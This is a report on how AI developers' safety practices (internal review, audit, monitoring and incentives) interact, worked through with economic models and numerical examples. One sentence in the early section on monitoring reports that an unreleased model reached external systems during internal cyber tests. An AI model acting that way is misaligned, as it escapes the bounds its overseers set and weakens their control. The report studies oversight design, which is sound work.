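# Whether AI Developers' Safety Practices Reinforce or Replace One Another: Review, Audit, Monitoring and Incentives

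## The four mechanisms and what it means for them to interact

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still mostly police themselves. They choose the tests that a new model must pass, name the people who may hold up a release, and decide how to treat an employee who reports a problem. They rely on four kinds of mechanism: internal review, audit, monitoring and incentives. Proposals for better practice tend to consider these one at a time, but a company uses several at once, and what one achieves may depend on which others are in place. An auditor learns more when staff have good reason to be candid, and adds less when a release committee has already caught the faults. Economists call two practices complements when having one raises the gain from adding the other, and substitutes when having one lowers it. Most of the evidence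 on whether safety practices are complements or substitutes comes from other industries.

### Review, audit, monitoring and incentives

Internal review means that people inside the developer assess a model or a decision before it goes ahead. At OpenAI, for example, leaders from across the company form the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads two reports before a deployment, one of which covers the safeguards and how well they work. It then judges how much risk remains and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release, and leadership decides. A board committee above the leadership can delay a major release until the company has resolved the safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments.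 These arrangements may change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A reviewer judges the model, while an auditor judges whether the company's controls, including the review, work as the company claims. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit". It can mean any audit by a company's own people or, in corporate governance, a specific unit that is independent of senior management, evaluates the company's risk management and reports to the board. The rest of this report uses the corporate-governance sense. Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, both seem to have such a unit (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*), but Schuett found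 no public sign of one at the frontier developers themselves.

In an external audit, an outside assessor sees information that the public does not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders with deep access to verify a developer's safety and security claims and measure its practices against relevant standards. Anthropic has gone some way towards this. It says that since April 2026 its policy on catastrophic risks has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect and remove some of the company's directors, to request external review of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such a review is compulsory only if the model counts as "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic judges the report significantly redacted. Reviewing a report is also narrower than the audits that Brundage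 and colleagues propose, in which auditors could examine governance records and model internals and interview staff.

Monitoring is continuing observation of either models or staff conduct. Any claim about monitoring should be clear about which it concerns, because the two raise different problems. An employee might resent being watched in a way that a model does not. As an example of model monitoring, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its monitoring across all stages of training.

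Incentive mechanisms change what people gain or lose by acting safely. They include pay terms, penalties and protection for whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which OpenAI (2026) addresses in its Frontier Governance Framework, forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who report a serious danger of catastrophe. Such a protection has to work against existing incentives. Researchers and engineers have strong reasons to develop and deploy quickly, as Schuett points out, and may play down a worrying test result without noticing. A promise to pause when safeguards fall short has a similar weakness, because a pause costs so much that the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

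### The three lines of defence

The usual picture of how these mechanisms fit together comes from corporate risk management. It is the "three lines of defence" model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors and now called the Three Lines Model. The first line is the operating teams, who build the product and manage its risks. In Schuett's mapping of the model onto an AI company, this line runs from the research lead on a single project up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer. The second line is the risk functions, which give the operating teams expertise but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board, while the first two lines are part of management. External auditors and supervisory authorities are outside the three lines and provide further assurance.

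Real organisations do not always keep the lines so distinct. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had handed the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to senior staff within existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders concerned all report to its head of safety (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). In the model, the important question is whether risk assessors answer to the people who build the product.

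The model's popularity soared after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, which Schuett cites, 88% said their organisation had implemented it, and in finance the figure was 96%. But he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The existing evidence is on internal audit by itself. For instance, one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared business units within the same company, and managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of the others. Because this compares audit with no audit, it cannot show whether audit achieves more when combined with a risk function or a bonus scheme.

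The case for the model nevertheless rests partly on a claim about how its parts interact. Board members outside management work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. On this account, an audit makes the risk report more useful, and the audit would have little to check without the report. Critics describe the opposite effect. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya: "When there are several people in charge—no one really is". If people in each line become less careful because the other lines exist, the lines are substitutes. A board that receives uncoordinated reports from many assurance providers can also suffer "assurance fatigue", and Schuett concedes that more assurance is not always better.

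The model has no line for incentives, which may be its largest omission. In banking, operating managers who had to weigh profit against risk often had incentives to choose profit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, has the same gap. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers as internal controls on models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. None of these layers changes what a manager gains by shipping early. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord also imposes no penalties on a company that ignores it.

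### The interaction formula

Let f(a, b) be the number of incidents that a company prevents in a year. Here a is 1 if the company has an audit and 0 if it does not, and b is 1 or 0 in the same way for safety incentives. The interaction between the two practices is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

A positive interaction value means that the practices are complements, and a negative one means that they are substitutes. Suppose that audit alone prevents 10 incidents and incentives alone prevent 15. The two are complements if together they prevent more than 25 incidents, and substitutes if they prevent fewer.

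| | Neither | Audit alone | Incentives alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0 | 10 | 15 | 40 | +15 |
| No interaction | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Substitutes | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 | −5 |

The formula is easier to read when regrouped as [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]. The first bracket is the gain from adding an audit where incentives exist, and the second is the gain from adding one where they do not. These gains are 25 and 10 for the complements, and 5 and 10 for the substitutes. The gains from adding incentives, with and without an audit, are 30 and 15 for the complements, and 10 and 15 for the substitutes. The difference between the two gains is the same either way, so if audit complements incentives, incentives also complement audit.

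Two practices can be substitutes and still prevent more incidents together than either would alone, as in the bottom row. Adding the audit would harm a company that already had incentives only if the joint figure fell below 15, for example to 12.

The sign of the interaction can also depend on whether incidents are measured by count or by proportion, so calling two practices substitutes or complements means little without stating the scale. Suppose that the company would suffer 100 incidents with neither practice, and that audit alone prevents 10, incentives alone prevent 15, and both together prevent 24. By count the practices are substitutes, with an interaction of −1, because 24 is one less than 10 plus 15. Audit alone leaves 90% of the incidents and incentives alone leave 85%, so if each cut the same proportion whether or not the other was present, together they would leave 90% of 85%,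 or 76.5%. They leave 76%, slightly fewer, so an analyst who works with percentage reductions would call them complements.

Writers on safety often praise a set of safeguards because one can make up for the failure of another. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) rate a combination of audits, covering the model, the systems around it and the company's governance, as the most resilient arrangement, because controls in other layers can detect or compensate for a weakness in one. Compensation is a form of substitution, since a layer adds less while other layers are working and can do more of its job. A backup may be well worth having, but it is different from mutual reinforcement. Brundage and colleagues describe a more likely case of reinforcement. They argue that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days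 or weeks as a system changes, and that continuous monitoring can reveal when this has happened. If so, monitoring makes the audit more valuable. Their argument is plausible, but they do not measure the effect.

### Three meanings of "complement"

People who call two safety practices complements may have any of three claims in mind, and different studies test them.

According to the formula, each practice raises the effect of the other. Testing this requires outcomes with neither practice, with each one alone, and with both. An experiment is the cleanest way to get them, because the experimenter can assign each practice at random and independently of the other. Randomising audit departments across whole companies is hardly feasible, as Schuett observes, so experimenters work with individuals and small tasks. To study real firms, researchers use regression to estimate the separate effect of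 each practice and test whether firms with both do better than the sum of those effects predicts. This method is vulnerable to selection bias, because firms choose their practices for reasons that may themselves affect the outcome.

A separate claim is that organisations tend to adopt the practices together, which surveys can test without data on outcomes. Managers who know that two practices reinforce each other have a reason to introduce both, so joint adoption is some evidence of complementarity, but it is weak because a shared cause would produce the same pattern. For example, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December 2026 the signatories of the White House accord agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of that month, and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31, 2027. If they keep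 to these dates, internal checking, external audit and board oversight will appear together at all six companies because all six signed the same accord.

The third claim is that both practices must be present for a good outcome. Set-theoretic methods, such as qualitative comparative analysis, test claims like this. They group cases by their combination of practices and look for the conditions that accompany success. The result depends on where the researcher sets the threshold for success. For the substitutes in the table, if success means preventing at least 18 incidents in a year, neither audit nor incentives alone is enough, but the two together are. Both are therefore necessary, even though each weakens the other. For the complements, if the threshold is 12, incentives alone are enough, so the audit is not necessary for success, even though each practice strengthens the other. Showing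 that both practices are necessary therefore does not show that they are complements, or vice versa.

### Limited staff and added-up scores

The sign of the interaction determines where a developer should assign its staff. Audits of the models themselves require AI safety specialists, who are in short supply, and major releases arrive roughly every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues note. These specialists would also be useful in review or monitoring. Suppose the staff needed for an audit could prevent 8 incidents by doing other work. A developer without safety incentives should set up the audit, which prevents 10. A developer that already has incentives should set it up if the practices are complements, since the audit then prevents another 25 incidents, but not if they are substitutes and it prevents only 5 more.

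Complementarity can also keep a cautious developer from finding a good bundle (the set of practices that a company has in place together). If each practice costs the equivalent of 18 incidents, audit alone produces a net loss of 8, incentives alone a net loss of 3, and the two together a net gain of 4. A company that tries one practice at a time will abandon each in turn and never discover that the pair is worthwhile.

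Raters who give a developer points for each practice and add them up assume that every interaction is zero. With 10 points for audit and 15 for incentives, a developer with both scores 25, but in the example it prevents 40 incidents if the two are complements and 20 if they are substitutes. This assumption can reverse a ranking. Suppose internal review alone prevents 8 incidents and earns 8 points. A developer with audit and incentives, which are substitutes, prevents 20 incidents. Another with audit and review, which are complements with an interaction of +6, prevents 24. The first developer prevents fewer incidents but scores 25 points to the second's 18.

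A rater who wanted to correct for this would need to know how the practices interact. Four practices make sixteen possible bundles and six pairs, and the interaction within each pair may depend on which of the other two practices the company has. Six companies signed the accord, and if they carry it out, their bundles will become more alike, leaving fewer comparisons that could separate the practices' effects.

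## Economic models of incentives and monitoring

There are so few AI developers to compare that some expectations about how their practices interact have to come from theory. Economists have modelled incentives and monitoring, but their models differ on whether the two reinforce or replace each other. In one model, measuring an employee's work better makes rewards more useful, while in another, an employer who can see what people do doesn't need rewards. Most of the disagreement arises because "monitoring" covers several activities that affect incentives in different ways.

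### Why complements are best changed together

The interaction formula covers two practices that a company either has or lacks. Supermodularity extends the idea to any number of practices. Take any two bundles, x and y. Let x ∪ y be the bundle with every practice that appears in either, and x ∩ y the bundle with only the practices that appear in both. A payoff function f is supermodular if, for every choice of x and y,

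f(x ∪ y) + f(x ∩ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y)

When x is audit alone and y is incentives alone, this means that their interaction is zero or positive. The definition also works for practices that vary in degree, such as bonuses of different sizes. The higher level of each practice then replaces the union, and the lower level replaces the intersection.

The mathematics of supermodularity goes back to unpublished work by Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott in the 1960s, and Topkis published the first results in 1978. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, set out what it implies for organisations. A payoff can be tested for supermodularity by checking the practices two at a time while holding the others fixed. Review, audit, monitoring and incentives make six pairs, and each pair has four possible settings of the other two practices, so there are 24 checks. If any check fails, the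 payoff is not supermodular. Some substitutes do not affect the argument, however. For example, two auditing tools may replace each other, provided that they interact only with the audit and not with the other three mechanisms.

If payoffs are supermodular, the gain from adopting several practices together is at least the sum of the gains from adopting each alone. The separate gains can all be negative while the joint gain is positive, as in the earlier example of audit and incentives. Milgrom and Roberts use this reasoning to explain why companies outside Japan often failed when they copied single features of Japanese firms, while some that adopted many features at once did well. Even managers who know exactly which set of practices they want may not achieve it, because results can worsen until the last practice is in place, and the company may take the decline as proof that the reform was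 a mistake.

Complements also tend to rise and fall together. If audits became cheaper, a company with supermodular payoffs would have no reason to cut back on any other practice and might expand all of them. Each expansion would raise the return on the others, so the total change would be larger than if the company could adjust only its audits. This is why researchers use joint adoption as evidence of complementarity.

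Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, point out that complementarity theory explains little about when complementarities arise or between which elements. Identifying which safety practices are complements, and when, requires a model of how people respond to them.

### Pay that depends on a noisy measure

The best-known model of this kind is the linear contract, which is the starting point of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In its simplest version, an employee chooses an effort e at a personal cost of ce²/2, so each further unit is harder than the last. Effort is worth 1 per unit to the employer, who sees only a measure of it, equal to e plus random noise with variance σ². The employer pays a fixed sum plus β times the measure.

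The employee adds effort until the reward for a little more, β, equals its cost, ce. Effort is therefore β/c. Noise in the measure also makes pay uncertain, with a variance of β²σ². If r is the employee's aversion to risk, this uncertainty is as bad as losing rβ²σ²/2 for certain, and the employer has to make up for it in fixed pay. The fixed sum only moves money between the two parties, so it drops out of the total. Their joint surplus is

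β/c − β²/2c − rβ²σ²/2

The terms are the value of the effort, its cost to the employee, and the cost of risk. Monitoring here means anything that lowers σ². Reducing σ² by one unit raises the surplus by rβ²/2. This gain is zero when β is zero and quadruples when β doubles. With c = 1 and r = 2, the surplus is as follows.

| | Noisy measure (σ² = 1) | Better measure (σ² = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reward (β = 1/3) | 0.167 | 0.25 |
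| Strong reward (β = 2/3) | 0 | 0.333 |

Better measurement adds 0.083 to the surplus when the reward is weak and 0.333 when it is strong, so the interaction is +0.25. Doubling the reward without improving the measure reduces the surplus to zero, because the cost of risk rises from 0.111 to 0.444. The surplus is greatest at β = 1/(1 + rcσ²), which gives the weak reward for the noisier measure and the strong reward for the better one.

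Suppose the better measure costs 0.12. On its own it brings in only 0.083, a net loss of 0.037. The stronger reward on its own loses 0.167. Together they gain 0.047 after the cost. If the company has to introduce them one at a time, it loses less in the meantime by starting with measurement. In a 1992 textbook, Milgrom and Roberts drew the general conclusion that monitoring and incentives are complements, so a company that ties pay closely to performance should also spend more on measuring performance.

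The complementarity appears in the surplus but not in the employee's effort. Effort is β/c regardless of the noise, so it is 1/3 in both cells of the top row and 2/3 in both cells of the bottom row, with no interaction. Better measurement reduces the employee's risk, but it changes effort only if the employer responds by raising the bonus. An experiment that fixed the bonus, varied the accuracy of measurement and counted safety failures could therefore find no effect and still be consistent with the model.

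In the linear model, the employer can pay only to reduce noise in the performance measure. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Costly and Flexible Monitoring* (Li and Yang, 2016) removes this restriction by letting the employer decide which differences in performance to record, with finer distinctions costing more. For example, the employer could combine a supervisor's evaluation and a customer's review into one score and sort the scores into "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". When an employee could shirk in several ways, the employer should spend most on detecting those that are hardest to deter. Li and Yang take the desired effort as given and look for the cheapest way to get it. Finer monitoring then reduces the amount the employer has to pay the employee, so spending on monitoring replaces spending on wages. In the textbook approach of Milgrom and Roberts, the employer can also choose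 a new level of effort, and better measurement makes it worthwhile to ask for more.

### When the employer can require safe conduct

Monitoring may also let the employer observe effort directly. The employer can then pay a fixed wage on condition that the employee exerts the best level of effort, 1/c. The employee bears no risk, and the surplus before subtracting the cost of monitoring is 1/(2c), or 0.5 in the example.

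In that case, adding a bonus to direct monitoring does not change the employee's effort. With neither monitoring nor a bonus, effort and surplus are zero. A bonus of 1/3 on the noisy measure alone gives a surplus of 0.167, and direct monitoring alone gives 0.5. With both, the employee still does exactly what the rule demands but also bears the risk in the bonus, so the surplus falls to 0.389. The interaction is −0.278, which means monitoring and incentive pay are substitutes here.

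The employer could also base pay on a perfect measure. With σ² at zero, the best reward rate is 1 and the surplus is again 0.5. So the same information could justify the strongest possible reward or none, depending on how the employer uses it. In practice, the choice probably depends on whether anyone can write the conduct down in advance. A developer can require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and check the access log to see whether they did. But it cannot write a rule telling a tester how to find a fault nobody has yet imagined, so it may have to reward the discovery.

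Even a rule depends on an incentive, since anyone who ignores it must stand to lose something, if only their job. Direct monitoring can therefore replace a bonus, but it still requires a penalty for ignoring the rule.

### Detection and penalties

In the usual economic model of deterrence, someone who weighs only gains and losses will not break a rule if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose skipping a safety test saves an engineer work worth 10, the company detects one skipped test in five, and the penalty is 40. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the engineer skips the test.

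The company can fix this by raising either the probability of detection to 0.3 or the penalty to 60. Either change brings the expected penalty to 12, which is enough, and making both achieves nothing more. Near the threshold, then, detection and penalties are substitutes. But neither deters anyone if the other is zero. For a company that starts with neither, a detection probability of 0.3 and a penalty of 40 work only together, which makes them complements.

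The result changes again with a whole workforce in place of one engineer, because people gain different amounts from cutting corners.

| | Probability 0.2, penalty 40 | Probability raised to 0.3 | Penalty raised to 60 | Both raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 8 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| One engineer with a gain of 10 | Skips the test | Runs it | Runs it | Runs it |
| Share who run the test, if gains are spread evenly from 0 to 20 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 90% |

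In the last row the interaction is 90 − 60 − 60 + 40, or +10 percentage points, so the levers are complements. If the gains ran only from 0 to 12, either lever alone would make everyone comply, and they would be substitutes again. Two studies of detection and penalties may therefore find opposite signs without contradicting each other, since their workforces may have been at different distances from full compliance.

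The trade-off between detection and penalties also has a limit, because an employer can take only so much from an employee. The penalty has to exceed 50 when the detection probability is 0.2, and 100 when it is 0.1. If the heaviest available penalty is 40, no policy deters violations unless the company detects more than a quarter of them. By the same rule, the audits in the White House accord, which carry no penalties, will deter a company only if a bad report harms it in some other way, such as through lost customers.

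### Rewards for speed and unmeasured safety

So far the employee has had one task, but most engineers have several, and some are much easier to measure than others. A manager can see whether a model shipped on time but may have no good measure of how carefully the team looked for faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom examine how rewarding one task affects the others when they all compete for the employee's limited attention.

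They assume that people will do some work for a fixed wage, until more would be unpleasant, and that within that limit they do not mind how they divide their effort. The employer can therefore ask for a sensible mix of speed and care. But if the employer adds even a small bonus for speed, and an hour spent on either task is equally tiring, the employee moves all the effort to speed because only speed earns the bonus. If the work is worthless without care, the best bonus for speed is zero. This holds even if the employer can measure speed perfectly and the employee does not mind risk, so the result does not depend on the noise that mattered in the linear model.

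In less extreme cases some bonus may survive. Suppose that the employer measures speed perfectly and safety not at all, and that people do some safety work without being paid extra for it. Let v₁ be the value of a unit of effort on speed, v₂ the value of a unit of effort on safety, and d the amount of safety effort that each unit of speed effort displaces. The best reward for speed is then

β = v₁ − d·v₂

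The employer should reward speed by its value minus the value of the safety work it displaces. Suppose a unit of speed is worth v₁ = 1 and displaces d = 0.5 units of safety work, each worth v₂ = 1.5. The reward per unit of speed should then be 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. If v₂ is 3, the reward falls to −0.5, so the employer should penalise speed even though it is valuable. Some speed work may instead make safety work easier, as when engineers automate tests that serve both purposes. Then d is negative, and the reward for speed should exceed its value.

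The effect of monitoring therefore depends on which task the company monitors. Measuring speed more accurately does not reduce the neglect of safety, and may worsen it if managers respond by raising the bonus for speed. Measuring safety lets the company reward both tasks, so it complements the reward for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom find signs of this in ordinary contracts. Piece rates, which pay for each item produced, are rare in manufacturing, and employers who use them often also monitor quality carefully. Commercial construction contracts commonly reward on-time completion, while home renovation contracts seldom do, although delays are a serious nuisance to homeowners. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality. They acknowledge that it may also arise because homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any timing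 clause.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also model an employer dividing tasks between two employees. They find that one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should do those that are hardest to measure, with weak rewards. The strong rewards then cannot draw effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. This is an economic argument for a separate risk function like the second line of defence, provided that its staff receive no bonus for shipping. It applies only if the tasks can be separated. For example, one engineer cannot write code quickly and leave a colleague to supply the care that writing it requires.

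The same model supports giving each task to one person alone, but for a different reason than the complaint that when several people are in charge, no one is. In the model, everyone who shares responsibility for a task must bear the risk that comes from measuring it imprecisely. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that two people's work on a task merely adds up, so a second person who might notice what the first missed has no special value. Internal review is meant to catch what one person misses, so the result is a weak argument against it.

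### Strong rewards and freedom from controls

An employer can also get more effort on a task by forbidding other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe such constraints as substitutes for performance incentives. They show why with a model of personal business during working hours, in which the employer can ban an activity completely but cannot limit how long people spend on it.

An employee with strong reasons to do the main job needs fewer rules. In this example, the employee from the linear contract, with c = 1, also has a side project. An effort of t on the project is worth 0.2√t to the employee, and the same effort on the main job would be worth t to the employer. The employee works on the project until a little more effort on it would bring no more than the reward for the same effort on the main job. At the weak reward of 1/3, that means an effort of 0.09. The project is worth 0.06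 to the employee, but the employer loses 0.09, so a ban makes sense. At the strong reward of 2/3, the employee puts an effort of only 0.0225 into the project, which is worth 0.03. This is more than the employer loses, so the employer should allow the project.

*The Firm as an Incentive System* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1994) applies the idea to whole employment arrangements. It explores the hypothesis that strong performance incentives, workers' ownership of the assets they use and freedom from direct controls are complements, and should therefore appear together across firms. It relates this hypothesis to evidence on sales forces. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper had already discussed studies of electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. This difficulty was the best predictor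 of the choice. The result fits the theory, because an employer can more easily stop its own staff from selling other companies' products. But it shows only which arrangements firms adopt, and regression studies try to establish whether firms that follow this pattern also do better.

Strong incentives can go with both more monitoring, as Milgrom and Roberts recommend in their 1992 textbook, and fewer direct controls, because monitoring and controls are different practices. Milgrom and Roberts use "monitoring" to mean measuring performance, which reduces the noise in pay and so makes a strong reward less costly. Direct controls are rules about what people may do, which reduce the need for a reward. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model, which contains both effects, the employer should raise the reward and relax the restrictions when performance becomes easier to measure. Firms with poor measures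 would then have weak rewards and many rules, which is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain bureaucracy.

A survey that asks companies how much they "monitor" staff would mix monitoring that complements incentives with monitoring that replaces them. A developer could use a log of who ran which model in performance reviews, where it would complement a bonus, or to enforce a ban on unapproved experiments, where it would replace one. Whether two practices count as complements or substitutes also depends on how they are labelled. "Freedom" and "control" are opposite ends of one scale, so saying that incentives complement freedom is the same as saying that they substitute for control. An analyst can always turn two substitutes into complements by reversing one scale, but if three practices all substitute for one another, no relabelling will make every pair complementary.

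The argument for freedom should be applied to safety with care, because the side project does harm only by displacing other work. An unapproved experiment with a dangerous model might harm people outside the company, and a large bonus for the main job would not reduce that harm if the experiment went ahead. A developer could reasonably relax its rules on how researchers spend their time while keeping strict rules on what they may do with a model.

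### The cost of misjudging an interaction

Since the sign is so sensitive to what a company monitors and where it starts, managers will often get it wrong. Siggelkow (2002), in *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes*, asks how much such mistakes cost. A manager chooses the levels A and B of two practices, and the result is

V = A + B + αAB − A² − B²

The squared terms are the costs of the practices, and α is their interaction, positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The manager believes that the interaction is α + δ, and so sets both practices at 1/(2 − α − δ). The loss compared with the best choice is

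δ² / [(2 − α)(2 − α − δ)²]

| True interaction | What the manager believes | Level chosen for each practice | Result | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | +0.5 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.111 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.333 | 0.013 |
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.286 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.007 |

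Mistakes about complements destroy more value than mistakes about substitutes. Siggelkow attributes this to how errors spread. A manager who overrates the interaction between practices A and B invests too much in A. If the practices are complements, the extra A makes more B look worthwhile, which makes still more A look worthwhile. If they are substitutes, the extra A makes B look less attractive, which corrects part of the error. The worst mistake in the table, overrating a complement, destroys the entire value of the practices.

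Scores that add up points for each practice correspond to the two middle rows, where the loss is three times as large for complements as for substitutes. In both cases, however, the loss is 25% of the best possible result, so it is larger for complements only because their best possible result is larger. When the manager is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the losses differ even as shares of the best possible result. A manager who believes the interaction is 0.5 higher than it is loses 100% of that result for the complements and 4% for the substitutes.

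Siggelkow gives the clothing company Liz Claiborne as an example of a firm that ignored interactions. In the early 1990s it began to let department stores reorder individual items and promised delivery within two weeks. It left the rest of its system alone, although its contract manufacturers in the Far East could not produce to order and it had invested little in information technology. Unsold stock piled up and the company had to write it off. Its accounting system did not report the cost of inventory, so managers were slow to learn what the change cost.

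Siggelkow concludes that firms should put more effort into learning about complements than about substitutes, and should consider placing strong complements under one manager if that manager would understand the interaction better. Doing so carries a risk, because when two managers each control one of two complementary practices, the average loss is smaller if their mistakes are independent than if they make the same mistake. Suppose the true interaction is +1 and each manager is equally likely to overrate or underrate it by 0.5. The average loss is 0.56 if they always make the same mistake and 0.32 if their mistakes are independent, because independent mistakes are in opposite directions half the time and largely cancel out.

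Milgrom and Roberts reached the opposite result in 1995 for errors in carrying out a plan. When chance pushes complementary practices away from their intended levels, the system suffers less damage if they all shift together, because they still fit one another. So a developer has reason to coordinate audit and incentives closely if it worries about uneven execution, and to want a second opinion if it is unsure how they interact.

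All these figures assume a smooth payoff, in which a small error leads to a small change in behaviour. Siggelkow warns that the results may not hold for payoffs with sudden jumps, and the deterrence rule has such a jump. If engineers gain 10 by skipping a test, a company that believes it detects 30% of skipped tests can set the penalty at 40 and expect full compliance, because the expected penalty is 12. If it really detects 20%, the expected penalty is only 8, and every engineer will skip the test.

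## The arithmetic of several checks on the same risk

Some interactions between safety practices follow from the way probabilities combine, not from how people respond to rewards and rules. They would appear even if every reviewer and auditor worked equally hard whatever the others did. People may work less hard when they know that someone else is checking, which would be a further effect.

### Two checks for the same flaw

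Suppose internal review catches a dangerous flaw in a new model with probability 0.6, and an external audit, which also tests the model, catches it with probability 0.5. If the two miss flaws independently, both miss with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so together they catch the flaw with probability 0.8. The audit raises the probability of catching the flaw by 0.5 on its own but by only 0.2 when review is already in place, so the two are substitutes. Their interaction, which is the combined probability minus the two separate ones, is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.3.

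That 0.3 is the probability that both checks catch the flaw, which simple addition counts twice. The interaction is always minus the probability that both succeed, even if the checks aren't independent. It is therefore never positive, and it is zero only when they never catch the same flaw. Two checks for one flaw can be complements only if one improves the other, for example because the auditor uses the reviewers' notes to decide where to look.

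As before, whether two checks are substitutes depends on the scale. If there are 100 incidents and two filters each halve the number, either filter alone prevents 50 and both together prevent 75. By count they are substitutes, with an interaction of −25, but by proportion they do not interact. Independent checks never interact on the proportional scale, so a proportional comparison is a good test of independence but a poor guide to spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises recommendations of layered defence for leaving out what each layer is worth. In this example, the first filter prevents 50 incidents, the second another 25 and a third would prevent 12.5, although each may cost the same.

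### Steps that must all succeed

A check prevents a flawed release only if someone detects the flaw, someone reports it to the people who can stop the release, and those people act. If these steps succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, the company stops the flawed release with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Making either escalation or action certain would raise this from 0.2 to 0.4. Making both certain would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. This is 0.2 more than the sum of the two separate gains, so the interaction is +0.2 and the two steps are complements. Improving one makes improving the other more valuable because success at one step counts only if the rest succeed.

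The standard economic model of such chains comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. Its name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model a product requires n tasks, and the worker on task i performs it with quality qᵢ, which can be read as the chance of doing it properly. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

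nB · q₁q₂…qₙ

where B is output per worker if everything goes perfectly. Raising one q adds more output when the others are high. Firms whose workers are good at the first n − 1 tasks therefore bid the most for a good worker at the last one, and the best workers end up together. If AI developers behave similarly, strong testing and strong escalation will turn up in the same companies, and researchers will struggle to separate their effects.

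When steps are complementary, the same improvement raises the final probability most if it is made to the weakest step. In the example, adding 0.1 to detection raises the final probability from 0.2 to 0.225, while adding 0.1 to escalation raises it to 0.24. However, the weakest step may also be the hardest to improve.

Kremer assumes that a firm cannot substitute quantity for quality, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Detection is an exception, because two independent reviewers who each catch 55% of flaws together catch about 80%. A company can duplicate detection this way much more easily than it can duplicate the decision to stop.

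### Review, audit and the power to stop a release

A release decision contains both patterns. Review and audit are parallel checks, since either may find the flaw, while detection and the authority to stop the release are steps in a chain. The chain's detection rate of 0.8 could be the joint rate of review and audit. After a warning, the other two steps lead to a stop a quarter of the time. The table gives the probability that the company stops a flawed release.

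| | One warning in four leads to a stop | Every warning leads to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Audit alone | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Review and audit | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Interaction of review and audit | −0.075 | −0.30 |

For a company that already has review, an audit adds 0.05 when warnings seldom lead to a stop and 0.20 when they always do. Audit is thus a substitute for review and a complement to the authority to stop. A company in the left-hand column would do better to postpone the audit and first make its warnings more likely to lead to a stop. If half of them did, review alone would achieve 0.30.

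An incentive mechanism such as whistleblower protection works on the escalation step, so in this arithmetic it complements every method of detection. Internal audit may also work on that step, because auditors can take a warning to the board when managers would withhold it. If each route independently delivers the warning half the time, at least one delivers it with probability 0.75.

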